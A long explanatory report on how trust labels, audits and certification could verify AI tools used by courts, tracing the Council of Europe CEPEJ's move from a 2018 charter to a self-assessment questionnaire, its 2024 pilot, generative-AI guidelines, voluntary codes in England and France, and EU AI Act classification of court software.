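# Trust labels for AI in courts: what a certificate would need to verify

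## What a trust label is, and which court systems it would cover

A trust label is a public mark indicating that a product or organisation meets stated criteria of trustworthiness, like the electrical safety mark on a kettle. Courts now use AI to transcribe hearings, remove names from judgments, sort incoming cases, search case law and draft text for judges, but hardly anyone who depends on these tools can examine them. Litigants have no access, judges have little time, and a ministry of justice that buys a tool knows mostly what the supplier has told it. With a label, a competent examiner would check the tool against written criteria, and everyone else would rely on the result.

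The value of a trust label depends on what backs it, which may be a charter, code of conduct, audit, conformity assessment or certification. People use these terms loosely, but a tool that drafts judgments can illustrate the differences. In February 2026, a pilot in Los Angeles County gave about six civil judges access to one such tool, Learned Hand, which condenses hundreds of pages of filings and helps draft tentative rulings, according to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026).

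### From a charter to a certificate

Trust labels and certification schemes define criteria and generally test them through an audit. Adra-e's *Report on Selection of AI Trust Label* (2023), an EU-funded review of such schemes, treats this as the main difference from codes of conduct, which generally have neither measurable criteria nor an audit. A code of conduct sets out how organisations that make or buy AI should behave. It might require a supplier to warn courts before changing the underlying model, but nobody has to check that the supplier does so. A charter is a less practical document that sets out principles, such as the ethical charter on AI in courts that the European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), a Council of Europe body, adopted in 2018. The supplier of a drafting tool can endorse every line of a charter without anyone having examined the software.

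A criterion is what must be true of the system, and an indicator is what someone observes to check it. "The tool must be transparent" is a principle, and it is hard to imagine a tool that would clearly fail it. "Every statute cited in a draft exists and was in force on the relevant date" is a criterion. The share of citations that pass in a sample of 500 drafts would be an indicator. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), a report by the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), includes among its examples ForHumanity, a non-profit that writes audit rules for AI and wants every rule to allow only two answers, compliant or non-compliant.

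An audit is the checking itself, and it can end in a list of findings with no pass mark. Two audits of the same tool may have almost nothing in common. CDEI distinguishes a bias audit, which looks for unfair bias in a system's inputs and outputs, from a compliance audit, which reviews whether a company follows its own policies and the law. So when a supplier advertises an "audited" drafting tool, the auditor may have compared its drafts for different groups of claimants or read the supplier's procedures manual.

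Conformity assessment is the broadest of these terms. The two international standards bodies, ISO/IEC (2020), define it as any demonstration that a product, process, system, person or organisation meets specified requirements. Testing, inspection and certification all count. This breadth matters to the ministry because a certificate for the supplier's management system is not evidence that the drafts quote the law correctly. Official usage is often narrower. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) uses the term only for checks before a product goes on the market, and the EU AI Act uses it for a legal procedure that applies to certain systems.

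ISO's *Conformity assessment* page defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. ISO/IEC call an assessment first-party if the provider does it, second-party if someone with a user's interest does it (here, the ministry), and third-party only if the assessor is independent of both. A consultant whom the supplier hires and controls still counts as first-party. Under these definitions, "self-certification", which fourteen EU member states favoured for AI according to Adra-e, is a contradiction in terms, and a supplier's own statement is properly called a declaration. Even a genuine certificate does not settle legal liability, since Gaia-X's *Attestation* reproduces the standard's note that such a statement does not by itself provide contractual or other legal guarantees.

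CDEI borrow a checklist from accountancy that works well enough for deciding what a proper certificate for the drafting tool should contain. It requires three parties (the supplier, the assessor and the court that relies on the outcome), a defined subject matter, suitable criteria, sufficient evidence and a conclusion. The subject matter must be more specific than "the company's AI". An assessor can examine "version 4 of the tool, drafting cost orders in civil cases, for the next twelve months", and a court can compare that description with what it has installed.

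A trust label can look the same whether it stands for a third-party certificate, a supplier's declaration or a signature on a charter, so a person who sees it on a court's website cannot tell which.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude people have towards a system, and trustworthiness is whether the system deserves it. CDEI uses "misplaced trust" for relying on a system that does not deserve it, and "unjustified mistrust" for forgoing a good one. A judge who signs a draft containing an invented precedent has misplaced trust. An example of unjustified mistrust is a court that keeps typing transcripts by hand because staff suspect a reliable transcription tool.

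So a label that only makes people more confident is not useful, and an opinion poll cannot show whether a label does more than that. Suppose half the drafting tools on the market are sound. If assessors give the label to 80% of the sound tools and 20% of the unsound ones, four out of five labelled tools are sound, and a ministry that relies on the label does much better than one that picks at random. If they give it to 80% of both kinds, half the labelled tools are sound, the same share as in the whole market, but buyers feel safer and may drop their own checks.

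In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill makes this argument about audit in general. She argues that trust is valuable to the person who gives it only if it is well placed, and that forms of audit that encourage trust in the untrustworthy are "not worth having". She sets two tests for any system of accountability: whether it makes those under scrutiny perform better, and whether it helps others place and refuse trust intelligently. A scheme can pass the first test without passing the second. O'Neill observes that trust fell during two or three decades of stricter accountability in public life, and she suspects this was partly because the resulting information was of little use to non-experts. A 200-page technical file on a drafting tool might likewise be excellent evidence without helping any litigant decide whether to trust the tool.

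There is also a commercial argument for labels. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) uses George Akerlof's "market for lemons" to argue that buyers who cannot tell good products from imitations discount all claims equally, so a careful supplier cannot recover the cost of being careful. Its best figures come from a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, of whom 73% thought that firms with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially and only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good. The survey was small and covered investors rather than court administrators, but the same problem seems likely to affect a ministry without its own AI specialists.

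### The parts of a court tool

"The AI" in a court is really several things stacked together, and an assessor can check one of them while leaving the rest alone.

The bottom layer is the base model, a general language model that often comes from a third party. CEPEJ's *1st AIAB Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Judiciary* (2025) describes two options for justice administrations, with Latin America in mind. They can rent a large American company's model as a cloud service and depend on that company, or develop their own system using an open-source model and local data. CEPEJ considers the second option more secure but more expensive. The next layer is adaptation, which can be further training on legal texts or standing instructions about the form of a judgment and the tasks to refuse.

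A court tool also depends on the data it consults while it works. *JuDGE* (2025), a benchmark for generating Chinese judgments, includes an example of such a drafting tool. Chinese judges typically reason by syllogism, with the law as the major premise and the facts of the case as the minor premise. The benchmark's stronger baseline therefore searches one collection of statutes and another of past judgments, then gives the results to the language model along with the case, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. If the statute collection lacks last month's amendment, the draft can be wrong even when the base model works correctly.

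The interface controls what goes in and what output the judge sees. Switzerland's Chat-TF is almost entirely interface. It strips identifying details from a query, sends the query to an outside chatbot such as ChatGPT, and puts the names back into the answer. The last part is the user and the court's rules for that user. The Superior Court of Québec's *AI Pilot Project Summary of Results* describes a pilot in which 22 volunteer judges had nine specialised assistants for 98 days, for jobs such as translating a text or correcting a citation. The court did not authorise the tools to draft judgments or interpret the law. A language model can usually do both, so no test of the model would have revealed this limit, which the court set as the deployer.

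Papakonstantinou and colleagues object that current evaluations nearly always cover only the model and its outputs, even though the effects on people depend on who uses the system, for what, and under what oversight. The objection is well founded for courts, because a high score for the base model does not show whether the statute collection is current, whether the interface leaks names, or whether the judge reads the draft before signing it.

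### What courts are using

CEPEJ's Resource Centre on Cyberjustice and AI is the fullest public list of these tools and sorts them into eight categories. CEPEJ's *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary*, adopted in June 2026, counts 176 tools, 51 of them added in 2025.

| Category | An example | Tools at end of 2024 | Added in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document search, review and large-scale discovery | Ukraine's database of the Supreme Court's legal positions | 32 | 9 |
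| Online dispute resolution | Amica (Australia) suggests parenting and property terms to separating couples | 7 | 3 |
| Prediction of litigation outcomes | The Case Law Engine gives Dutch prosecutors an indication of possible outcomes | 3 | 2 |
| Decision support | OLGA (Stuttgart) analyses and classifies diesel-emissions complaints that often exceed 100 pages | 41 | 33 |
| Anonymisation and pseudonymisation | ANOM (Switzerland) spots experts' names and land-plot numbers and proposes them for removal | 19 | 11 |
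| Triaging, allocation and workflow automation | LexNET (Spain) reads an incoming document and fills in the form that routes it | 38 | 14 |
| Recording, transcription and translation | Spain's "Textualisation" turns recorded hearings into searchable text and identifies speakers | 13 | 5 |
| Information and assistance services | Portugal's Practical Guide to Justice answers citizens' questions in conversation | 17 | 25 |
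| All tools | | 125 | 51 |

The columns add up to more than their totals because many tools belong to two categories. CEPEJ classed 33 of the 51 new tools, about 65%, at least partly as decision support, compared with 33% of the earlier stock. This category covers software that summarises texts, extracts information or calculates scales for sentencing and compensation. CEPEJ attributes the increase to large language models for legal research and drafting. It has received no reports of a fully automated decision without human supervision.

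These are rough counts of entries on a list. Most of the information comes from CEPEJ's network of national contacts. Some countries enter each module of a larger system separately. CEPEJ also noted in the first report that states tend to classify almost any new IT product as AI, so some of the 176 entries are ordinary software.

The categories would also make a poor basis for deciding what a label covers. Bulgaria's new tool appears under prediction of outcomes, yet it also drafts judicial acts from binding case law and decisions selected by senior judges. Chat-TF appears under transcription and translation. An assessor who chose tests by category would check the Bulgarian tool's forecasts but might never check its drafts. A certificate would therefore have to name the task. Similarly, the EU AI Act's high-risk category for courts depends on what a system is intended to help a judge do.

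AI is reportedly making legal work faster, but in the 2026 report CEPEJ find no evidence so far that it makes justice fairer or decisions more accurate. They also find that authorities often pursue the technology for its own sake, without a clearly defined problem, and that countries have no systematic way of collecting and analysing data on what the tools do. This lack of data largely explains the lack of evidence, so the tools may be helping or harming without anyone knowing. It is also a problem for the more ambitious proposals, such as that of Papakonstantinou and colleagues, who want certificates to rest on verified good outcomes. For most court tools, the data needed to verify such outcomes do not exist yet. An assessor today could test whether a drafting tool cites real statutes, but could not tell whether litigants get better judgments because of it unless the courts first kept records.

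### Who would rely on a label

Four groups would look at the same mark and want different things from it.

The buyer, usually a ministry or court administration, has to decide whether to pay for the tool and use it. CDEI says buyers need evidence from developers and vendors that justifies deployment. The buyer of a drafting tool needs to know whether this version works on the court's own kind of case, in the court's language, and within its legal duties. The buyer can read a long report and use the contract to hold the supplier accountable for it.

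A judge needs to know what a tool tends to get wrong, and therefore what to check. A label that shows only that the tool passed is little help with that. One English judge quoted by New Law Journal uses AI to find internal inconsistencies in his draft judgments and does not always agree with it. This is about the right way to use AI, but it requires some idea of where the tool is weak. Many judges may be getting no help with this. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Building Trust in AI through Justice* cites a 2023 UNESCO survey in which 44% of judicial operators had used AI for work and only 9% had received guidance.

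The litigant wants to know whether AI was used in their case, what it did, and how to object. According to CDEI, affected people need to understand enough to exercise their rights. A certificate is of limited help here because it covers a tool's general performance rather than its use in a particular case. Even if 99% of a tool's citations are correct, the losing party's case may have involved the other 1%, so they need a way to challenge the judgment whether or not the tool is certified.

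Members of the public with no case pending ask only whether courts that use such tools still deserve confidence, and most will never read an assessment. *Public attitudes towards AI assurance*, research by Thinks Insight & Strategy for the UK government, found that people generally neither want nor need detailed information to trust an AI system, and rely on shortcuts such as certification, as they do with other products. This reliance on shortcuts is the best argument for having a label, and also the reason a bad one could do so much damage. O'Neill gives the example of school league tables, which anyone can read only because somebody has decided that a pass in one subject is worth the same as a pass in any other.

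## The Council of Europe's plan for a court AI label, and what replaced it

Between 2018 and 2021, CEPEJ moved from a charter towards a certificate for court AI, then decided not to create one. Courts instead got a questionnaire to fill in about their own systems, even though CEPEJ's own expert and working group had already concluded that self-assessment would not be enough.

### The five principles

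CEPEJ's *European Ethical Charter on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in judicial systems* (2018) sets out five principles, each on a single page, for anyone who designs, uses or regulates AI that processes judicial decisions and data.

The first principle is respect for fundamental rights. A tool needs a clear purpose, and it must not weaken access to a judge, the fairness of the trial or the judge's independence. CEPEJ prefers that designers build in these protections from the start, which it calls human rights by design. Non-discrimination means that a tool must not reproduce or aggravate existing discrimination, and that it needs particular care where it handles sensitive data such as ethnic origin or health. Quality and security requires that the court decisions a system learns from come from certified sources and reach the learning software unaltered, and that the system run in a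 secure environment. Transparency, impartiality and fairness requires methods that people can understand and outside experts can audit. The last principle, "under user control", requires that judges and other professionals be able to go back to the decisions and data behind a result, and to depart from that result. Litigants must also be told of any AI processing of their case and have the right to object, so that a court hears the case directly.

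CEPEJ already had some form of certification in mind. The charter's introduction calls for an "external and independent expert assessment", and its section on transparency suggests that public authorities could grant certification and review it regularly. But the only instrument CEPEJ attached was a checklist for self-evaluation. The principles are also flexible. For transparency, the first option is complete technical openness, but where trade secrets prevent this, a plain-language account of the tool's performance and risks of error may be enough, so two suppliers could disclose very different things and both say that they follow the charter.

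### Turning the principles into checks

In December 2020 CEPEJ adopted Matthieu Quiniou's feasibility study on certification, *Possible introduction of a mechanism for certifying artificial intelligence tools and services* (2020). Quiniou, a Paris barrister and academic, tried to use the charter to derive indicators that an assessor could verify objectively. He arrived at about seventeen criteria and, for each, named a method of checking and what to examine, such as the data, the search engine or the interface. The table gives one example for each of the charter's principles.

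| Principle | Proposed indicator | Proposed check |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for fundamental rights | The search engine does not profile judges | Run searches from accounts with different search histories and compare the results |
| Non-discrimination | The data contain no tags that could be linked to a party's sensitive characteristics, such as home address or income | Inspect the data sets; change one detail at a time, such as a surname, and compare the results |
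| Quality and security | The system already has certification to ISO/IEC 27001, a standard for information security | Confirm that an accredited body issued the certificate |
| Transparency, impartiality and fairness | The source code is public, or the supplier hands it over in confidence | Examine the entire source code |
| Under user control | Defendants learn that AI is involved in their case and can refuse it | Look for a banner that they must click, and confirm that a refusal sends the case to an ordinary court |

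These checks differ in how much they would catch. Changing a surname and repeating a search tests the software itself, and a biased tool could fail. The security certificate doesn't cover data quality, which is half of the principle it is meant to verify. The weakest criterion is "no human rights violation", because the proposed check is a report explaining how the designers took fundamental rights into account, which any competent supplier could write.

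None of the criteria concerns how often a tool is right, partly because of when they were written. Quiniou was thinking mainly of search engines and "predictive justice", and CEPEJ's working group had asked for a focus on the latter. He thought the scheme had a limited risk of becoming obsolete because he had tied his indicators to two basic types of AI that he expected to last. Those types have lasted, but his list, written for search and prediction, doesn't cover invented statutes, which CEPEJ added to its own list of risks three years later.

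The two types are systems that follow rules written by their designer and systems that learn patterns from data. An assessor can read a rule-based system's decision tree and spot a discriminatory criterion. Quiniou thought this was much harder with learning systems. He also expected them to keep changing in use, so a lasting certificate could cover only fixed elements such as the data sources. For the rest, he proposed continuous monitoring, either by an "artificial intelligence officer", modelled on the data protection officers that many European organisations must appoint, or by a program that CEPEJ would develop and connect to each certified system.

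He also leaned towards making certification compulsory. He argued that if a voluntary scheme demanded the full source code, the companies with the most advanced algorithms might forgo the certificate to keep their code secret. Any additional requirement in a voluntary scheme, not only source code disclosure, gives suppliers more reason not to apply. He considered letting suppliers assess themselves, but found self-assessment alone hard to reconcile with the demands of certification, especially in a field as sensitive as justice.

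All of this would have needed an institution. Quiniou's model was the European Pharmacopoeia, a set of Council of Europe standards that medicines must meet before they can be sold in 39 countries. The directorate that runs it employs about 400 people. For court AI, he suggested starting with four or five people to prepare the scheme, then adding staff to examine and inspect systems as applications and fees came in.

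### Why CEPEJ dropped the full label

At first the plan went ahead. The Council of Europe announced the study in *Artificial intelligence and cyberjustice at the heart of discussions*, where it suggested that it could be a pioneer in the field and promised its Committee of Ministers an action plan in 2021.

That February, CEPEJ's working group on the quality of justice compared three ways of getting the charter applied: publicising it through translations and training, writing technical guidance that developers could use to evaluate their own products, and certification. According to CEPEJ's *Meeting Report* (2021), the group found publicity and guidance useful but "not sufficient" to ensure that companies and public bodies put the charter into practice, so it chose to concentrate on certification. It wanted to begin with a light label, for which staff would look at the interface and at statements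 and reports from the project's owner. An advanced certificate might follow after a trial period, with more complex criteria, engineers to check them and a heavier burden on companies. The light label would have been cheap to run but would have relied largely on what applicants said about themselves.

Ten months later, in its revised roadmap of December 2021, CEPEJ (2021) recommended five other measures in place of a "fully-fledged labelling initiative". It had put off adopting its roadmap for a label in June, in light of discussions with the European Commission and others. The Commission had by then proposed the law that became the EU AI Act. CEPEJ explained its decision in less than a page. It understood that the draft law would regulate high-risk AI, including AI in the field of justice, and make certification compulsory for it. Developers, users and national regulators would be mainly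 responsible for compliance with fundamental rights. The Council of Europe was also exploring its own binding instrument on AI. Finally, CEPEJ mentioned a proposal to reconsider the "added value and sustainability" of an independent label, but it gave no costs and didn't say who had made the proposal.

The argument from EU law is reasonable but limited. A supplier that had to pass a compulsory EU procedure would have little interest in a second, voluntary one with overlapping criteria. But only 27 of the Council of Europe's 47 members at the time belonged to the EU, so the argument was weak for the other 20, and the EU's text was still a draft. The doubt about sustainability is stronger. Under Quiniou's plan, the hiring of examiners depended on applications and fees, and few suppliers might have applied once the EU had its own procedure. CEPEJ did not explain why it now gave priority to guidance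 for self-evaluation, which its working group had found insufficient in February.

The other measures were a pilot of the guidance, an advisory board of five experts, the Resource Centre and training.

The label partly survived. Under the same roadmap, a program "can receive a label indicating AI charter conformity" once someone has applied the new assessment tool thoroughly and published the documentation. CEPEJ did not specify who would award the label, which answers would be good enough or whether anyone would check them, though it expected that outside auditors might use the tool. Publication alone would be useful, since lawyers and researchers could challenge a false answer. But neither edition of the assessment tool mentions the label, nor does the report on the tool's pilot. CEPEJ had also suggested adding evaluations and labels to entries in the Resource Centre. *Best practices in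 promoting the use of AI applications*, by Radu, who compiled the first entries for CEPEJ, says they give a tool's name, area of use, year, type of authority, audience and country, with a link. It mentions no field for evaluations or labels.

### The questionnaire

CEPEJ adopted the assessment tool in December 2023 and revised it in June 2025. Quiniou wrote it with Alexandra Tsvetkova, a fellow member of the advisory board. CEPEJ's *Assessment Tool for the Operationalisation of the European Ethical Charter* (2025) contains 29 questions, mostly with yes-or-no boxes. Four describe the system and its context. The rest follow the charter: eight on fundamental rights, one on non-discrimination (with many sub-questions), seven on quality and security, four on transparency and five on user control.

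Officials who acquire software for courts and managers who supervise its development are meant to answer the questions before the court buys a system or starts building one. They can repeat the exercise when the system is updated. If the software comes from outside, they can ask the supplier to complete the form, for instance as part of a bid. CEPEJ recommends that a supervisory group then discuss the answers. No independent assessor is required, so this is a first-party assessment when a court examines a system it built or a supplier fills in the form, and a second-party assessment when a court examines a product it may buy.

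At ten points, an unfavourable answer leads to a warning that the court should reconsider deploying the system. One warning appears if nobody has clearly defined the problem the system is meant to solve, and another if the system makes decisions but cannot give legal grounds for them. The warnings are only advisory. The form has no score or pass mark, and nobody has to attach evidence or publish the result.

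The questionnaire is better at revealing whether someone has thought about a risk than at measuring it. Question 26, for example, is whether the system is likely to provide erroneous or misleading results. Any system that transcribes speech or drafts text will sometimes do so, and a court that answers "yes" then chooses from a list of precautions. Courts are not asked for an error rate, so the completed form could be identical for a tool that gets one citation in ten wrong and one that gets one in ten thousand wrong.

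It can still help a ministry without AI specialists by giving it a list of 14 risks and some awkward questions for the supplier, such as who audited the system for bias, whether it was trained only on official data, and whether trade secrets prevent anyone from inspecting the code. The ministry could also later hold the supplier to any written answers in its bid.

### What the 2024 pilot tested

When CEPEJ adopted the tool, it invited its secretariat to test the tool on an AI system. In 2024, authorities in four countries each used it to assess their own system, while CEPEJ clarified the questions in meetings. *Report on the First Use of the Self-Assessment Tool for AI Systems* (Quiniou, 2025) gives the results.

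Italy assessed GIADA 2, which sorts and allocates criminal cases. A contractor built it to the judiciary's specifications. It takes its data directly from the courts' case management system, which records every login and change. The Italian respondents reported that the system was auditable, that legal and ethics professionals had annotated the data, and that audits had found no bias.

Spain and Estonia both assessed transcription systems. The Spanish ministry built its system from two openly available models, Whisper and Pyannote, and keeps the model and data on a restricted network. It acknowledged that the system makes mistakes and said it warns users about them. Estonia's system, Salme, also generates reports of hearings, and a person takes over if it fails. The Estonian respondent disclosed that nobody had audited the model, or the third-party model it is built on, for bias. On protecting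 personal data, the respondent answered "Many security solutions, no third-party providers", which contains no details an outsider could check.

France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, the Cour de cassation, assessed its system for replacing identifying details in judgments before they are published. The court expects to handle three to five million decisions a year once the publication programme is complete. Its staff built the system on CamemBERT, a French public research model, and run it on internal servers. They had audited the code, the model and the data, found and corrected a bias, and written a second algorithm that alerts human annotators to the less reliable results.

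The participants had no difficulty with the form, though they asked for clearer wording in two questions. They considered it a useful addition to the audits they had already done and a possible future standard. So the pilot is decent evidence that court staff can understand and complete the questionnaire. The French and Estonian answers also suggest that it can bring out unflattering facts when respondents are candid.

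It is much weaker evidence that the answers are reliable, because nobody set out to verify them independently. For example, Italy's completed copy of CEPEJ's *Assessment Tool for the Operationalisation of the European Ethical Charter* (2023) shows problems that are missing from the summary by Quiniou, an expert who had helped to write the questions. He attributes the bias audits of GIADA 2 to the judiciary's own team and "third parties". On the form, the third party is the company offering the system, and the box for an independent external audit is empty. The Italian respondents also answered "no" when asked whether users get a clear indication that they are dealing with AI, whether the system is likely to make errors, and whether the judiciary has appointed an officer to protect human rights. The summary omits all three answers, although the form's guidance says that courts should clearly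 indicate to users, before deployment, that they are dealing with AI. Someone who read only the summary would get a better impression of GIADA 2 than someone who read the form.

The choice of systems also limits the findings. Quiniou classes all four as limited-risk, and they represent only three of the nine categories in use at the time. Nobody tested the questionnaire on decision support, outcome prediction or automated dispute resolution, where he thinks assessment matters most. Decision support is also the largest category in the Resource Centre. Three of the questions most worth testing applied to none of the four systems under the form's rules: whether a human alternative exists, whether the system can justify its results in law, and whether it plays a part in decisions to deprive someone of liberty.

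All four systems were also already in use or being prepared for use, although CEPEJ designed the form mainly for the stage before a court buys or builds a system. The authorities had already done their own audits and had good reason to continue, so the pilot could not show whether bad answers would stop a purchase. To test this, CEPEJ would need to follow some real procurements, preferably including a system with known faults, and have two teams fill in the form separately to see whether their answers agree.

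The June 2025 revision addressed the form's wording. Question 21 had asked both whether the source code was auditable and whether a trade secret might hinder an audit, but it had only one pair of boxes, so "yes" could mean either. The new version asks only about auditability and mentions secrecy as one possible limit. Quiniou had also recommended new questions for low-risk systems and a clearer separation by risk or type of use, but the revised form has the same 29 questions in the same order.

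### What the guidelines on generative AI add

Many courts have meanwhile started using general chatbots and writing assistants. In October 2025 CEPEJ surveyed its network of national contacts, and 46% of the 33 respondents said their courts used generative AI. Of these, 74% mentioned standard products such as Microsoft Copilot or ChatGPT, and 52% mentioned tailored ones. Two months later CEPEJ adopted its *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025), which are more concrete than the charter.

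CEPEJ advises courts to start from a problem and to use generative AI only if ordinary software would not solve it well. They should then introduce it in phases, starting with administrative jobs such as extracting names and dates from documents, followed by help with routine orders. Case-law research and proposed drafts come last, and the drafts should be limited to highly standardised procedures. Courts should pilot the technology in matters such as payment orders and small claims, where all the evidence is in documents. In cases that involve minors or a person's liberty, it should provide only technical support.

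An assessor could verify much of this from documents. CEPEJ wants contracts with commercial suppliers to prohibit retraining on judicial data without express authorisation, set rules for destroying data, require regular security audits and settle who is liable for a breach. An assessor could check for these clauses by reading the contract, though it is harder to establish whether the supplier obeys them. The assessor could also check for the positive evaluation that must precede the last phase, the plan for going back to the old system, and the record of whether generative AI played any part in a decision.

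Checking other requests requires a test. CEPEJ recommends automatic validation of legal citations and an alert whenever the system cannot match a passage to an official source. An assessor could plant fifty invented provisions in a set of drafts and count the alerts. The requests for bias audits and for comparisons of results with one detail changed are testable too. But the guidelines set no threshold, so a court whose system caught thirty of the fifty could say that it had followed them. CEPEJ also expects "measurable improvements" in response times and consistency but does not say how large they should be.

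Much of the text about judges urges them to take a critical, even dissenting, attitude to what the system proposes, avoid excessive confidence in it, fully understand its limitations and review its output thoroughly. This is good advice, but an assessor cannot inspect an attitude, and a judge who skims a draft may believe the review was thorough. A court can prove that its judges attended a training course, but attendance doesn't show that they review the output thoroughly.

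Another demand looks technical but is no easier to verify. CEPEJ wants courts to use only interpretable models that reveal their internal decision-making, and it warns against explanations that merely simulate compliance. Nobody can yet show that a large language model meets this demand, since the reasoning it gives may not match the process that produced its answer. Taken literally, the demand would exclude the systems CEPEJ wrote the guidelines for.

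The rules on judicial independence are easier to check. Judges may opt out of AI suggestions and need not justify departing from them, so an assessor could check that the interface has an opt-out and that no form asks judges to give reasons for departing from a suggestion. However, CEPEJ recommends elsewhere that procedural law determine when the system operates, without the judge having to activate it. That is compatible with the opt-out only if the system runs by default and the judge can switch it off.

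CEPEJ does not require a particular assessment of all this. Courts "could" use the 29 questions or HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's general method for assessing how AI affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The guidelines also recommend independent technical audits, in proportion to the risk, but do not define who counts as independent.

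## Voluntary codes and compulsory requirements

A requirement is compulsory if the law forbids anyone to sell or use a product that does not meet it, and voluntary if a supplier can ignore it and still do business. Some standards fall in between because no law imposes them, but a buyer or gatekeeper makes them a condition of sale or access. For example, a ministry that accepts bids only from companies certified to ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, makes that standard compulsory for anyone who wants the contract.

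Such conditions have unusual force in the court software market because it has so few buyers. A company that sells software for drafting judgments may have only one possible customer in a country, so that customer's conditions work much like law. They would have far less effect on a company that sells mainly to law firms.

A voluntary promise can have legal consequences. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans displaying a trust mark without the necessary authorisation, and a trader who advertises a code of conduct and then breaks a firm, verifiable commitment in it may be misleading consumers. But the directive protects consumers, not courts, so a ministry that wants to enforce a supplier's code should write it into the contract.

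### The planned code in England and Wales

The Online Procedure Rule Committee makes binding rules for online proceedings in the civil and family courts and tribunals of England and Wales. *First pilots under Online Procedure Rules go live* (Hilborne, 2026) reports that the first pilots began on 29 September 2026, for social landlords' possession claims in three county courts. The committee has so far preferred a voluntary code for AI.

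The Online Procedure Rule Committee's *Statement on future priorities and next steps* (2026), published in July, describes this code as the committee's immediate priority. The code will contain standards for inclusion, for technology and data, and for the responsible and ethical use of AI. It will be non-binding, but the committee hopes that all providers in the digital justice system will follow it, including those that help people settle disputes early. The committee plans to publish the code with its response to a 2025 consultation. It originally expected to respond in early 2026, but neither the response nor the code seems to have appeared by early December.

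The best guide to the code's likely content is the Online Procedure Rule Committee's consultation draft, *Inclusion Framework and Pre-Action Model for the Digital Justice System* (2025). Under the draft, providers should use AI responsibly, involve a person in every decision with legal consequences, offer the option of human review, monitor whether the technology works as intended, and publish information about how they use and test it. An assessor could check for human involvement by following some cases through the system. The duty to publish is looser, since one provider could meet it by publishing the full results of a test on 5,000 cases and another by stating in a paragraph that it tests its product regularly.

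The committee also suggested that compliance might later become a condition of public procurement, inclusion in official lists of services, or access to the courts' systems through an application programming interface (API), which lets two programs exchange data. Under the API condition, a service that helps tenants recover deposits would have to meet the standards before it could send completed claims straight to the court. A chatbot that only explains tenants' rights doesn't need an API connection, so this condition would not affect it, although its provider might still want it on an official list.

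The consultation drew 47 responses. The Online Procedure Rule Committee's *Digital justice system* reports that some respondents wanted the committee to supervise directly or work closely with existing regulators, and warned that the standards might otherwise remain aspirational. Others feared that heavy requirements would deter small firms and new entrants. The committee had also asked whether compliance required accreditation or evaluation by some body. Its July 2026 statement mentioned neither accreditation nor conditions of access, so for now the plan is for a voluntary code, with no stated duty on anyone to check compliance.

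Its scope may also be a poor fit for a court AI label, because the 2025 drafts were mainly about the services people use before going to court. They apply more clearly to a chatbot that advises a tenant than to a tool that helps the judge decide the tenant's case.

### The French suppliers' code

French legal technology companies wrote their own code, the *Code de conduite de la legaltech sur l’IA Générative*. The legal technology group of France Digitale, an association of start-ups and investors, adopted the first version in November 2024. A copy signed in January 2026 lists some eighteen companies, including the legal research services Doctrine and Lexbase. The code includes judges among the professionals who use generative AI products for legal work.

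Several of the commitments are more specific than anything in the English drafts. Signatories promise to tell users when they are reading AI-generated content, to name the language model behind each product and its supplier, and to say whether the model is open-source or proprietary. They commit to keeping users' data on servers in the European Economic Area, informing users if a transfer elsewhere becomes necessary, and not training models on users' documents without prior consent. They also promise to show the sources of an answer where technically possible.

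A customer can easily see whether the company has named its model. The promise about training data is at least as important to a court, but a customer has no practical way to verify it. The commitments on bias are vaguer. Companies promise to "work to limit" bias in the data for models they train themselves. This doesn't cover the training data of models they rent, though they also promise to regularly audit all their products in use.

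The companies do those audits themselves. The code provides for no outside checker, no customer complaints procedure and no penalty, not even removal from the list of signatories. It is therefore useful mostly as a source of contract terms. A court could copy the clauses on model names, server location and training into its own agreement and add a right of inspection, which would give it much stronger assurance than a company's signature on the code.

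### Which court tools the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act puts its heavier duties on high-risk systems. For courts, point 8(a) of its Annex III, which SpringLex (2024) reproduces, includes systems meant for use by a judicial authority, or on its behalf, to help establish the facts and the law and apply that law to the case. It also includes systems meant for similar use in alternative dispute resolution.

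A tool in this category is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence the decision. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended Act, lists the four situations in which this exemption applies. The tool may perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already completed, detect patterns or deviations in earlier decisions without replacing human assessment, or do preparatory work for an assessment. A tool that profiles people is always high-risk.

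The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a page on its AI Act help desk, applies these rules to typical court software.

| Task | Classification | Reason or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a judgment or its reasoning | High-risk | The tool helps to interpret and apply the law |
| Drafting small-claims decisions or payment orders from templates | High-risk | The output is too close to the decision for an exemption |
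| Selecting precedents by analysing the facts of a case | High-risk | The tool suggests how the law applies to those facts |
| Sorting new claims by type | Exempt | The exemption ends if the tool makes substantive recommendations on admissibility |
| Searching published case law in ordinary language and summarising the results | Exempt | This is a narrow procedural task |
| Improving the style of a judge's own draft | Exempt | The content must stay the same |
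| Transcribing hearings | Outside the category | This could change if AI then picks out the key arguments |
| Building a timeline from the evidence | Outside the category | The tool must organise the material without evaluating it |
| Assigning cases by workload and specialisation | Outside the category | This could change if the tool also assesses jurisdiction |
| Anonymising judgments | Outside the category | This is ancillary administration |

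The provider of an exempt tool must write down why the exemption applies before selling the tool, show this reasoning to the authorities on request, and register it. The provider of a tool outside the category has none of these duties. So a supplier of case-law search in ordinary language would have to register its product, while a supplier of hearing transcription would not. Yet a wrong word in a transcript can do a litigant at least as much harm as a poor search result. The Commission acknowledges that inaccurate transcripts may affect fundamental rights, but considers that this doesn't bring transcription within the wording of the Act.

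The Commission's treatment of timelines is harder to defend. A case file can contain thousands of events, and a useful chronology has to leave most of them out. A tool that omits the email showing when a company learned of a defect influences how the judge understands the facts, even if it never "evaluates" anything in the Commission's sense.

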